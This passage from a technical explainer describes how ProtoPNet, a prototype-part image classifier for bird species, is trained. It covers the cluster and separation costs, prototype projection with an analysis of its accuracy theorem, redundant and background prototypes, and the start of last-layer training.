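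The maximum similarity over all the cells is much better than the average at detecting a small part in a large picture. An average would take repeated parts into account, but it would dilute a part that appears only once. In a 7 × 7 map with one patch at a similarity of 4.61 and the other 48 at 0.10, the maximum is 4.61 and the average is 0.19. If no patch matched and all 49 were at 0.10, both would be 0.10.

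*Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) describes a later version by Barnett and colleagues that averages the similarity scores of the 5% of patches closest to the prototype, instead of taking just the highest score. This is only two or three patches in a 7 × 7 map, so the change matters more with larger maps. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) describes a network for geographical data that multiplies each similarity map by a grid of location weights before taking the maximum, so the same pattern can score high in one place and low in another.

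Most of the later networks listed in *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) keep the plain maximum but change the similarity measure. Some represent each prototype as a probability distribution. Others use cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. According to *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (Moffett, Willard and colleagues), cosine similarity makes ProtoPNet much less sensitive to its training settings.

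### What one score implies about another

The 2,000 scores are not independent evidence, because the prototypes all lie in the same space. If a patch is at distance $a$ from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance $b$ from another, then by the triangle inequality the patch's distance to the second prototype must lie between $|b-a|$ and $b+a$.

If two prototypes are 0.5 apart and a patch is 0.1 from the first, the patch is between 0.4 and 0.6 from the second, so its similarity to the second is between 1.33 and 1.98. A photograph's score for a prototype is the maximum similarity over all its patches, so this photograph scores at least 1.33 for the second prototype. Two prototypes that lie close together will therefore score high on the same photographs, and the second adds little information beyond the first.

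Soria and colleagues use such limits to work out which scores are enough to guarantee a prediction. In one version, a program lists scores from highest to lowest. Every score not yet listed must lie between 0 and the lowest listed score, so the program can calculate the best and worst possible result for each class. It adds scores until no other class could overtake the predicted one. The number of scores needed varies from image to image, so a fixed list, such as the ten highest, may be too short to guarantee the prediction.

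### How the maximum and the logarithm affect training

Max pooling also limits what the network can learn from each photograph. In the example with four cells, B's score depends only on the bottom-right cell, so the gradient for that score comes only from that cell, even though the bottom-left cell's similarity is nearly as high. If a higher score would lower the loss, gradient descent will bring the bottom-right cell and the prototype closer together. Changing the backbone's weights will usually move the other cells too, because all of them pass through the same filters. But each step that raises the score tends to bring the closest patch closer still, so a patch that happens to be closest early in training can remain the closest.

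The shape of the logarithm causes a second difficulty, because the similarity score hardly changes when a prototype is far from a patch. Moving a prototype 0.01 closer to a patch raises the similarity by about 0.21 from a distance of 0.1, but by only 0.0006 from a distance of 3.16. The classification loss therefore does little to move a prototype that starts far from every patch. Chen and colleagues also add a cluster cost to the loss, which uses the squared distance directly. The same step lowers the squared distance by 0.002 from a distance of 0.1 and by 0.063 from a distance of 3.16, so the cluster cost has the strongest effect on prototypes that are far away.

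## Training stage one: shaping the feature space

ProtoPNet learns its features in the first of three training stages. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the backbone, the two added layers and the prototypes together, while the last layer's weights stay fixed. Chen and colleagues want the patches that matter most for recognising a species to lie close to that species' prototypes, and the clusters around different species' prototypes to lie far apart.

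### The objective

Stage one minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CrsEnt}_i+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sep}$$

where $\mathrm{CrsEnt}_i$ is the cross-entropy for training image i, n is the number of training images, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are positive constants. The other two terms are the cluster cost and the separation cost. Both depend on $q_{ij}$, the squared distance from prototype j to the nearest latent patch of image i:

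$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j\in O_i}q_{ij}$$

$$\mathrm{Sep}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j\notin O_i}q_{ij}$$

Here $O_i$ is the set of prototypes of image i's class. For a bird photograph, the cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any of the 49 latent patches and any of the ten prototypes of the right species. The separation cost is the negative of the smallest squared distance between any of those patches and any of the 1,990 prototypes of the other species. Minimising the sum therefore shrinks the first distance and increases the second. The separation cost was new with ProtoPNet.

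On its own, the separation cost has no lower limit. Prototypes can leave the 0 to 1 range during training, so moving them all far from the data would make Sep very negative. This would also raise Clst by about the same amount, so the total loss would rise as long as $\lambda_1$ is larger than $\lambda_2$.

### Both costs for one image

The feature map with four cells from the previous section can illustrate both costs. Suppose the image shows a clay-colored sparrow, and prototypes A = (0.8, 0.2) and B = (0.3, 0.9) belong to that species. Two more prototypes, C = (0.6, 0.4) and D = (0.9, 0.9), belong to the Brewer's sparrow. The squared distances are:

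| Cell | Vector | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (0.9, 0.2) | **0.01** | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Top right | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.18 | 0.20 | **0.02** | 0.32 |
| Bottom left | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Bottom right | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The smallest number in the columns for A and B is 0.01, so this image contributes 0.01 to the cluster cost. The smallest in the columns for C and D is 0.02, so the image contributes −0.02 to the separation cost.

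Gradient descent on the cluster cost brings A and the top-left patch closer. Gradient descent on the separation cost moves C and the top-right patch apart. Neither cost acts on B or D for this image.

Moving a prototype away from one patch can bring it closer to another. If C moves directly away from the top-right patch to (0.7, 0.3), its squared distance to that patch grows to 0.08, but its squared distance to the top-left patch is now only 0.05. The image's contribution to Sep improves from −0.02 to −0.05, and the next step pushes C away from the top-left patch instead.

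### Why the last layer stays frozen

In this stage, Chen and colleagues fix the weight from each prototype to its own class at 1 and its weights to all other classes at −0.5. With ε = 0.0001, the four prototypes in the example have similarity scores of 4.61, 2.60, 3.93 and 1.42. The logit for the clay-colored sparrow, the correct species, is 4.61 + 2.60 − 0.5 × (3.93 + 1.42), or about 4.53. The same calculation gives the Brewer's sparrow 1.74, and softmax over the two logits gives the clay-colored sparrow a probability of 0.94. Prototype C matches closely, which lowers the clay-colored sparrow's logit by 1.96 and raises the Brewer's sparrow's by 3.93.

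If the last layer could change too, training could reduce the cross-entropy without improving the features. For example, it could give C, a Brewer's sparrow prototype, a positive weight to the clay-colored sparrow, so that C would count as evidence for another species. Chen and colleagues freeze the layer so that training can reduce the loss only by moving patches and prototypes. Training can cycle through the three stages more than once, and they set these particular values only for the first pass.

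The exact value of −0.5 matters less than it might seem. Let $S_k$ be the sum of the scores of class k's prototypes, and $T$ the sum of all scores. The logit of class k is then

$$S_k-0.5\,(T-S_k)=1.5\,S_k-0.5\,T$$

$-0.5\,T$ is the same for every class, and adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so weights of 1 and −0.5 give the same probabilities as weights of 1.5 and 0. With weights of 1 and 0, the right species in the example would have a probability of 0.87 instead of 0.94. A match with a wrong-class prototype would still increase the loss by raising the wrong class's logit, but the gap between that logit and the right class's would change by only two-thirds as much.

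When Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) retrained ProtoPNet for *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, they started the other-class weights at 0 because they could not get a sparse last layer with −0.5. By the calculation above, this should make little difference to the first stage.

### Two terms that push the same way

Suppose training moves C until its nearest patch is a squared distance of 0.20 away. The image's contribution to the separation cost falls from −0.02 to −0.20. C's similarity score also drops from 3.93 to 1.79, which raises the right species' probability from 0.94 to 0.998 and so reduces the cross-entropy.

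The cross-entropy and the separation cost both favour prototypes that are characteristic of one class. A prototype that stands for a plain brown wing would match several kinds of sparrow, and each match with a photograph of a species other than its own would increase the cross-entropy and could increase the separation cost.

The cross-entropy has little effect once the network classifies an image confidently. In the example, its gradient with respect to C's score is about 23 times smaller after the move. The separation cost's gradient is about three times larger, because the gradient of a squared distance is proportional to the distance. The separation cost therefore keeps moving patches away from prototypes long after this has stopped mattering for the classification.

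The separation cost acts on one wrong-class prototype per image, whereas the cross-entropy depends on all 2,000 prototype scores.

### What the loss leaves open

For each image, the cluster cost counts only the closest prototype of the image's class. If one of a species' ten prototypes closely matches the head in every photograph, that species adds almost nothing to Clst, wherever the other nine are. The 2017 model's $R_1$ pulled every prototype towards some training image, but ProtoPNet's loss has no such term. The cluster cost pulls strongly on a distant prototype, but only if it is the closest of its class for some image. Otherwise, only the cross-entropy draws it towards its own class, and does so weakly at a distance.

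No term in the loss requires the ten prototypes of a class to differ, and duplicates can increase the class's logit under the frozen weights. Each of the ten has a weight of 1, so each good match adds to the logit, even if they all match the same patch. If B in the example were a copy of A, it would score 4.61 instead of 2.60, and the gap between the two species would widen by 3.0. Several prototypes can therefore end up representing a species' most recognisable part. In 2023, Wang, Liu and colleagues noted in *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* that duplicates are common in ProtoPNet and the networks derived from it.

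Schlinge and colleagues looked for redundant prototypes in their retrained ProtoPNets by comparing the five highest-scoring prototypes for each test image. The five tended to peak at nearby positions, and their vectors were close together. This shows that redundancy can occur, but a better-trained network might have less of it. The retrained networks reached only 70.2% accuracy on the birds, and Schlinge and colleagues expected their training setup to be worse than the original.

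The loss also doesn't require prototypes to fall on the bird. Training uses only the species label, so if most photographs of a species share a background that is rare elsewhere, a patch of that background can reduce all three terms as effectively as a wing can. Wang and colleagues show examples from a ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone, where the sooty albatross, the Florida jay and the summer tanager each have one prototype on the bird and another on the background.

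Chen and colleagues also found background prototypes. The training patches nearest to these prototypes usually came from several classes, so Chen and colleagues use that mix of classes as a signal for pruning after training. This check would miss a prototype of a background that is typical of a single species. Still, ProtoPNet may have less trouble with background prototypes than some of its successors. Schlinge and colleagues found that its prototypes overlapped the background less than those of ProtoPool and PIP-Net, two later networks whose classes share prototypes.

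### Prototypes far from the class boundary

Wang and colleagues argue that the cluster and separation costs together push prototypes as far as possible from the classification boundary, where the predicted class changes, while keeping them within their own class's data. They call these trivial prototypes because they represent features that are easy to learn. The sea behind an albatross may be one such feature. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, rely instead on the training points closest to the boundary, which are hard to classify.

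They first compared the two losses on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. In a small network, ProtoPNet's loss put the prototypes far from the boundary between the classes, while their own loss put them near it, close to where a support vector machine's support vectors lie.

The new loss compares prototypes by the dot product of their unit-length vectors, which is 1 for identical prototypes and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each pair of classes, it takes the two least similar prototypes, one from each class, and makes them more similar. The separation cost, weighted six times as heavily as for the trivial prototypes, still pushes patches away from wrong-class prototypes, which are now close by. This should force the backbone to learn finer differences between species.

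Their full network has two branches on one backbone and adds up their logits. One branch learns support prototypes in this way. The other learns trivial prototypes, with an extra loss that takes the two most similar prototypes of each pair of classes and makes them less similar. Each branch has half of the prototypes. Their results on CUB-200-2011, the standard set of bird photographs, include the following:

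| Network | Accuracy, VGG-19 (cropped photos) | Accuracy, ResNet-34 (cropped photos) | Share of activation on the bird (full photos) | Mean activation outside the bird, relative to inside (full photos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 77.6% | 78.6% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| Trivial prototypes only | 81.2% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 34.5% |
| Support prototypes only | 81.8% | 83.0% | 63.9% | 28.7% |
| Both | 83.2% | 83.5% | 66.4% | 28.1% |

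Trivial prototypes alone give most of the gain over ProtoPNet. Across the six backbones Wang and colleagues tried on cropped photographs, support prototypes beat trivial ones by only 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. Much of the gain probably comes from changes made in both branches, which use a different similarity measure from ProtoPNet's and a loss that encourages the prototypes within a class to be perpendicular.

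Another of their experiments makes it harder to attribute ProtoPNet's lower accuracy to its prototypes' distance from the boundary. On full photographs with a ResNet-50 backbone, a network without either new loss reached 86.5% accuracy. Pulling the prototypes of different classes together raised this to 87.5%, but pushing them apart also raised it, to 87.2%. Using both kinds of prototype gave 88.0%, so the two seem to complement each other, and neither position is clearly wrong.

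The evidence on backgrounds is stronger. Mean activation outside the bird, relative to inside, falls from 34.5% with trivial prototypes to 28.7% with support prototypes. Wang and colleagues also trained both kinds on five bird categories. Some trivial prototypes for the Laysan and sooty albatrosses showed the surface of the sea, while the support prototypes fell only on birds. A background shared by two similar species doesn't help tell them apart, so it makes sense that prototypes near the boundary would tend not to fall on it.

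### Redundant prototypes and neural collapse

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, trace redundant prototypes to the cross-entropy. They start from neural collapse, a pattern that can appear late in the training of ordinary classifiers. By then the classifier gets nearly every training image right, and further training shrinks the variation within each class. The features of a class converge on their mean, and the means of the different classes spread out symmetrically. Jia and colleagues argue that if all the latent patches of class c converge on the mean $\mu_c$, its prototypes must follow:

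$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbf{p}_{c,k}^{(t)}=\mu_c\quad\text{for every prototype } k$$

where t is the training step. They expect loss terms that merely discourage similar prototypes to fail in the end, because the cross-entropy can overpower them.

One way to prevent two prototypes of a class from coinciding is to require the prototypes of each class to be perpendicular vectors of length 1. The optimiser restores this property after every step. A prototype's score is its largest squared dot product with any patch, multiplied by a learned weight. A penalty sets the weights of unneeded prototypes to exactly zero, and most bird photographs end up with three active prototypes out of the initial ten. Two further loss terms concentrate each prototype's activation in a small area and discourage overlap between these areas.

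With a ResNet-50 backbone, this network reached 88.4% accuracy on the bird images, against 84.0% for ProtoPNet. Without the perpendicularity constraint, its accuracy fell to 85.2%, and its consistency score, which measures how reliably a prototype falls on the same body part, fell from 76.8 to 65.0.

The constraint clearly helps their network, but it would help against duplicates whatever caused them. Jia and colleagues don't measure whether variation within classes shrinks as ProtoPNet trains. Their argument also requires a strong form of neural collapse, one that affects every patch. If the collapse were complete, the head, the wing and the sky in one photograph would have the same vector, and the activation maps would be flat. Chen and colleagues' woodpecker prototypes matched the head and the wing separately, so their network had not collapsed completely. A milder version, in which only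 the best-matching patches become more alike, seems more plausible and would be enough to produce duplicates.

Perpendicular prototypes can also respond to the same patch. A patch of (0.7, 0.7) has a dot product of 0.7 with both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, measured how often this happens in a network that gives each class five fixed, perpendicular directions. Their collapse score is 0% if a class's five prototypes peak in five different cells of the feature map and 100% if they all peak in one. On the birds it averaged 77.3%, or about two different cells. They then added a softmax across all prototypes at each position, so a patch that strongly activates one prototype can only weakly activate the rest. The score fell to 1.7%, and accuracy rose from 82.0% to 85.6%.

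This suggests that prototypes need to compete for patches to show different parts of the bird, although even then two neighbouring cells may both show the head. It is not a direct test of Jia and colleagues' method, because the directions in OPAL are perpendicular in the network's output, while the filters that produce that output can resemble each other.

*Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images. Their prototypes also become redundant, even though no class labels pull features towards a class mean. The paper attributes this to training the encoder and the prototypes together under one loss, which lets the network take shortcuts. The amount of collapse varies widely with the objective. In DINOv2, one such network, collapse reached 98% for the prototypes that describe whole images but 15.9% for those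 that describe patches.

ProtoPNet also trains its backbone and prototypes together, so the same mechanism could affect it. Learning the prototypes separately might reduce the effect, but ProtoPNet would then lose an advantage over the bag-of-visual-words model, whose clusters never adapt to classification errors.

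## Training stage two: projecting prototypes onto training patches

The prototypes learned by gradient descent in stage one are unlikely to match any latent patch of a training image exactly. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training images of its own class. Projection is a search that uses no gradient descent, so the backbone and the last layer do not change.

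In symbols, Chen and colleagues update prototype j by

$$\mathbf{p}_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{\mathbf{z}\in Z_j}\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_j\|_2$$

where $Z_j$ is the set of all latent patches from training images of the prototype's class, and arg min picks the patch with the smallest distance. They limit the search to one class because each prototype stands for a part of that class. Without the limit, a clay-colored sparrow prototype could land on the head of a Brewer's sparrow, and the user would see one species as evidence for another.

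### Searching the training photographs

The search is a loop over the training photographs:

1. The program starts with an empty record for each of the 2,000 prototypes.
2. It runs a photograph through the backbone, which gives 49 latent patches.
3. It measures the distance from each patch to each of the ten prototypes of the photograph's species.
4. If a patch is closer to a prototype than the patch on record, the program records the new patch's vector, along with its photograph, row and column.
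5. After the last photograph, it overwrites each prototype with the vector on record.

*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) defines a projected prototype by the same four items. The network needs only the vector to classify images, and the program uses the other three items to find the right region of the photograph when it draws the prototype for the user. The paper also treats the set of images to search as a separate choice, although they usually come from the training set.

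In *ProtoPNet*, the code package by Chen, Li and colleagues, the search uses the original training photographs, cropped to the bird, so the user sees an undistorted photograph. Stage one uses an enlarged training set with rotated, skewed and mirrored copies. Some prototypes may therefore have to move farther, because a prototype that settled near a patch of a skewed copy has to move to a patch of an original.

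Each bird species has about 30 original training photographs, so each prototype has about 30 × 49 = 1,470 candidate patches. Projecting all 2,000 prototypes therefore requires about 2.9 million distances. A single batch of 80 photographs in stage one requires 7.8 million, because the network compares every patch with the prototypes of every species. Most of the computation in projection is therefore running about 6,000 photographs through the backbone. This is much less than one pass over the enlarged training set in stage one, which covers about 240,000 images and also requires gradients.

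Chen and colleagues say that projection adds no time complexity to training. Projection still takes time, but time complexity describes only how the amount of work grows with the size of the problem. They compare projection with a convolutional layer followed by global average pooling, a common combination in standard networks. The convolutional layer computes a dot product between every filter and every patch, and the pooling averages the results. Projection computes distances between prototypes and patches and keeps the minimum, so the work grows in the same way.

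### An example with three candidates

Suppose a clay-colored sparrow prototype is at (0.7, 0.3) after stage one, and the species has only three training photographs. The table lists the best-matching patch from each photograph and one from a photograph of a Brewer's sparrow. For simplicity, assume each patch remains its photograph's best match after the prototype moves. The scores use ε = 0.0001, as before.

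| Photograph | Patch | $d^2$ before | Score before | $d^2$ after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-colored sparrow 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.02 | 3.93 | 0 | 9.21 |
| Clay-colored sparrow 2 | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.04 | 3.26 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Clay-colored sparrow 3 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.09 | 2.49 | 0.17 | 1.93 |
| Brewer's sparrow | (0.65, 0.35) | 0.005 | 5.28 | 0.045 | 3.14 |

The Brewer's sparrow patch is closest to the prototype, but it isn't a candidate because it belongs to the wrong species. The patch from photograph 1 is the closest of the three candidates, so the prototype moves to (0.8, 0.2).

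Photograph 1 now has the highest possible score. Photographs 2 and 3 show the right species but have lost 0.86 and 0.56. The Brewer's sparrow has lost even more, which helps the network, but with other numbers its score could have risen. The search uses only distance and doesn't account for how a move affects the classification. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* notes that moving the prototypes can raise the cross-entropy and so reduce accuracy.

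### What projection secures

After projection, each prototype is identical to the encoding of a patch from a known training photograph. A similarity score then measures how close that encoding is to the same backbone's encoding of a patch from the new photograph.

Without projection, the program could still show the nearest training patch as an illustration, but the score would measure similarity to the prototype, which is a different point. Suppose a prototype lies 0.5 from its nearest training patch and a new patch lies 0.1 from the prototype. The new patch would score 4.61, but it is at least 0.4 from the training patch shown, so comparing the two patches directly would give a score of at most 1.98.

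Projection also brings back prototypes that drifted away from the data during stage one. *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which applies the design to brain-wave recordings, gives this as a second reason for projection, besides linking each prototype to a real training example. The prototypes move freely again between projections.

Further training of the backbone breaks the match between a prototype and its training patch. The prototype is a copy of the vector that the backbone produced during the search, and it does not update when the backbone changes. In the example, suppose another round of stage one changes the encoding of the patch in photograph 1 from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.83, 0.18). Even if the prototype stays at (0.8, 0.2), the squared distance between the two is now 0.0013, and the photograph's score for its own patch drops from 9.21 to 6.57. Gradient descent will usually move the prototype as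 well.

Training can return to stage one after a projection, but the prototypes must then be projected again. After the last projection, only the last layer may change. Its weights determine how much each score counts towards each class, but don't affect how patches are encoded or where prototypes lie.

### Two prototypes on one patch

If two prototypes of a class have the same nearest patch, projection makes them identical. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019), which uses the same projection rule, points out that nothing prevents this. Stage one makes it more likely because several prototypes of a species often come to represent the same recognisable part.

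In an example from Chen and colleagues, the second and third best-matching prototypes for a common tern are the same vector, each with a weight of 1.323 to the common tern class. They argue that this is not a problem because the pair is equivalent to one prototype with a weight of 2.646. That is true of the calculation, but an explanation that lists both prototypes shows the user the same evidence twice, and the network has one fewer distinct part to use when comparing an image with the species. Because of such duplicates, a network often has fewer distinct prototypes than its designers specified.

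Exact duplicates seem to be rare. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-121 backbone that reached 78.3% accuracy on the birds. It had ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and 63 of the 9,000 same-species pairs were identical, so at most 63 of the 2,000 prototypes were redundant. Another 93 pairs were less than 0.15 apart, the paper's threshold for prototypes that look alike. Near-duplicates therefore remain after projection when their nearest patches differ.

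### When projection cannot change a prediction

Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about how projection affects classification (Theorem 2.1). Roughly, if projection moves the prototypes only a short way, the network still correctly classifies any image that it classified correctly by a wide margin before.

Take an image of class c. For each prototype, let $\mathbf{b}$ be its position before projection and $\mathbf{a}$ its position after, so that it moves a distance of $r=\|\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\|_2$. Let $d$ be the distance from $\mathbf{b}$ to the image's nearest latent patch, and let $d'$ be the same distance measured from $\mathbf{a}$. The theorem has the following conditions, where δ is some number between 0 and 1:

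- (A1) The patch of the image that is nearest to a prototype before projection is still the nearest afterwards.
- (A2a) Each prototype of a wrong class moves at most $r\le\theta d-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where θ is the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ and $1-1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$.
- (A2b) Each prototype of class c moves at most $r\le(\sqrt{1+\delta}-1)\,d$, and $d\le\sqrt{1-\delta}$.
- (A3) Every class has the same number of prototypes, $m'$.
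- (A4) The last layer has a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and 0 to all others.

Under these conditions, projection lowers the logit of class c by at most

$$\Delta_{\max}=m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and raises the logit of any other class by at most the same amount. The prediction therefore can't change if class c leads the runner-up by at least $2\Delta_{\max}$ before projection.

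For example, with δ = 0.21, $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ is 0.1, so a prototype may move up to a tenth of its distance to the image's nearest patch, or slightly less if it belongs to a wrong class. With ten prototypes per class, $\Delta_{\max}$ is 7.7.

#### The right class

The fall in one prototype's similarity score is the old score minus the new one:

$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}-\log\frac{d'^2+1}{d'^2+\varepsilon}=\log\left(\frac{d^2+1}{d'^2+1}\cdot\frac{d'^2+\varepsilon}{d^2+\varepsilon}\right)$$

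The proof bounds each of the two fractions on the right. For the second fraction, the triangle inequality gives $d'\le d+r$. By condition A2b, this is at most $\sqrt{1+\delta}\,d$, so the squared distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + δ. Adding ε to the numerator and denominator can only bring the fraction closer to 1, so it is also at most 1 + δ.

A2b also requires $d^2\le1-\delta$, so the numerator of the first fraction is at most 2 − δ. The denominator is at least 1, so the fraction is also at most 2 − δ, and the score falls by at most $\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$. Each of the $m'$ prototypes of class c has a weight of 1, so the logit falls by at most $m'\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$.

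#### The wrong classes

For a prototype of a wrong class, the danger is a rise in the score. This equals

$$\log\left(\frac{d'^2+1}{d^2+1}\cdot\frac{d^2+\varepsilon}{d'^2+\varepsilon}\right)$$

Since θ is at most $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$, the squared distance again grows by a factor of at most 1 + δ, so the first fraction is at most 1 + δ.

The second fraction is large if the prototype moves much closer to the image. The triangle inequality also limits this, because $d'\ge d-r$. By condition A2a and the definition of θ, it follows that

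$$d'\ge\frac{d}{\sqrt{2-\delta}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ge\frac{d+\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{2-\delta}}$$

Squaring both sides gives $(d+\sqrt{\varepsilon})^2\le(2-\delta)\,d'^2$. The left side is at least $d^2+\varepsilon$, so the second fraction is at most $2-\delta$. The product of the two bounds is the same as for the correct class.

*ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) proves the same bound for a network that merges similar prototypes from different classes. That version has no equivalent of condition A1, and the projection theorem doesn't need the condition either. When a prototype moves by $r$, its distance to every patch changes by at most $r$. The smallest of these distances therefore also changes by at most $r$, even if a different patch becomes the nearest.

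### How much the theorem guarantees

With ten prototypes per class, the theorem applies to few predictions. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) approaches 2 when δ is near 0 or 1 and peaks at 2.25 when δ is 0.5, so $\Delta_{\max}$ lies between 10·log 2, or about 6.9, and 8.1. The correct class's logit must exceed the runner-up's by at least twice $\Delta_{\max}$, or between 13.9 and 16.2. Even a difference of 13.9 means that softmax makes the correct class about a million times as probable as the runner-up.

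In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the network correctly classified a Lincoln sparrow with a logit of 22.749, against 14.891 for a Henslow sparrow, so the correct class led the runner-up by at most 7.9. With that network's twelve prototypes per class, the theorem requires a lead of at least 16.6. The comparison is rough because these logits come from a finished network whose last layer had already changed.

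#### A tighter bound

Oddly, $\Delta_{\max}$ never falls below 6.9. As δ approaches 0, the conditions allow the prototypes almost no movement, so the possible change in the logits should also approach 0.

The floor arises because the proof adds two worst cases that cannot occur together. For the right class, the first fraction exceeds 1 only if the prototype moves closer to the image, and the second only if it moves away. Moving closer raises the score, so the score can fall only if the prototype moves away. The first fraction is then below 1, and the score falls by at most $\log(1+\delta)$. The same reasoning limits the rise for a wrong-class prototype to $-2\log(1-\theta)$.

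With δ = 0.21, these limits are 0.19 and 0.21 per prototype. For ten prototypes per class, a lead of 4.0 is then enough, compared with 15.5 under the published bound. This tighter bound doesn't require $d\le\sqrt{1-\delta}$, but it still depends on the prototypes moving only a short way.

#### The last layer's weights

Condition A4 doesn't match the weights in stage one, where each prototype is connected to every other class with a weight of −0.5. With these weights, a logit also depends on the 1,990 prototypes of the other species, so it could change by more than $\Delta_{\max}$.

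The guarantee about the prediction still holds in a modified form with weights of 1 and −0.5. These weights make the difference between two logits 1.5 times what it would be with weights of 1 and 0. The required lead also becomes 1.5 times as large, between 20.8 and 24.3, so it is no harder to achieve. After stage three adjusts the weights, the theorem no longer applies to later projections in this simple form.

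#### Images that break the movement condition

The conditions also fail for the training image that supplies a prototype's new patch. That patch is the one in the image nearest to the old prototype, so $d$ and $r$ are equal. Condition A2b would require $r$ to be at most 0.42 times $d$, which is impossible unless the prototype was already on the patch. This failure does no harm, because $d'$ becomes 0 and the image's score for the prototype rises to the maximum.

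Other training images of the class can break the condition with worse results. The condition requires $r$ to be less than 0.42 times $d$, so the image's nearest patch must be at least 2.4 times as far from the old prototype as the patch that projection chose. Photographs 2 and 3 in the example do not meet this requirement. Photograph 2 loses 0.86, which is more than the theorem allows for one prototype at any value of δ.

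Such failures are more likely when patches cluster well. If a prototype sits in the middle of a group of patches from many photographs, several of them will be almost as close to it as the nearest one. The damage is still limited for the photographs in the search. Projection chooses the nearest of all their patches, so $r$ is never larger than $d$. The distance can therefore at most double, and the score for a prototype of the photograph's own class falls by at most log 4, or 1.39. This limit does not apply to test photographs, because their patches are not among the candidates.

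#### How far prototypes really move

The theorem is useful only if real prototypes meet its movement conditions. For a prototype of the right class, A2b limits both $r$ relative to $d$ and $d$ itself. The largest move that satisfies both limits is about 0.17, which occurs at δ = 0.64.

In *ProtoSolo*, Peng, He and Chen (2025) trained ProtoPNet without projection and measured how far its prototypes were from their nearest training patches. The distance, presumably an average, was 1.36 on the birds and 1.16 on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models. Both distances are about seven or eight times the largest move the theorem allows.

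The tighter bound doesn't help at such distances. If the prototypes of the right class each moved 1.36, the guarantee would apply only if every one of them were at least 3.3 from the nearest patch of the image. The similarity score at that distance is only 0.09, so the guarantee would cover only images that matched none of their own species' prototypes.

These measurements may overstate how far prototypes move in normal training, which projects them several times and so keeps returning them to the data. The cluster cost should also shorten some moves, although it acts only on the prototype closest to each image. Still, the measurements give no reason to think the theorem applies to many images in practice.

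### Accuracy with and without projection

Peng and colleagues also compared the accuracy of networks trained with and without projection. In their own design, *ProtoSolo*, only the best-matching prototype of each class counts, and prototypes are compared with whole 7 × 7 layers of the feature map instead of single cells.

| Network and dataset | Distance to nearest training feature without projection | Accuracy with projection | Accuracy without projection |
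|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 1.36 | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 1.16 | 86.1% | 89.9% |
| ProtoSolo, birds | 0.01 | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| ProtoSolo, cars | 0.01 | 89.1% | 89.5% |

Accuracy was lower with projection in all four cases. The differences were small for ProtoSolo, whose prototypes were already almost identical to real features. This fits the theorem's general idea that moving prototypes a short distance reduces accuracy very little.

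The only large drop is ProtoPNet's 3.8 percentage points on the cars, and projection may not explain all of it. In another of Peng and colleagues' experiments, a ProtoPNet with a single prototype per class reached 87.7% on the cars, above the 86.1% for ten prototypes with projection. The 0.6-point loss on the birds is a more plausible measure of projection's effect on accuracy. That loss is small given how far the prototypes had to move, and the theorem can't explain why.

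Peng and colleagues conclude that projection is unnecessary, since the prototypes stay closely associated with image features without it. Their measurements support this for ProtoSolo. For ProtoPNet, they rely partly on a cosine similarity of 0.93 between the prototypes and their nearest bird patches. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated vectors whose numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 already have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. A distance of 1.36 between a prototype and its nearest training patch gives a similarity score of only 0.43, so by ProtoPNet's own measure the patch would illustrate the prototype poorly. For comparison, a clay-colored sparrow received a score of 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

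The comparison also doesn't isolate the immediate effect of projection, because training the last layer afterwards can recover some of the lost accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that this training improves accuracy without changing the prototypes.

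## Training stage three: the sparse last layer and the pruning of prototypes

After projection, the last layer still has its weights from stage one, which are 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class. The third stage trains these weights while the backbone and the prototypes stay fixed. In the bird network, the last layer connects 2,000 prototypes to 200 species with 400,000 weights, of which 2,000 connect a prototype to its own class and 398,000 connect one to another class.

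Chen and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CrsEnt}_i+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{j\notin P_k}|w_{kj}|$$

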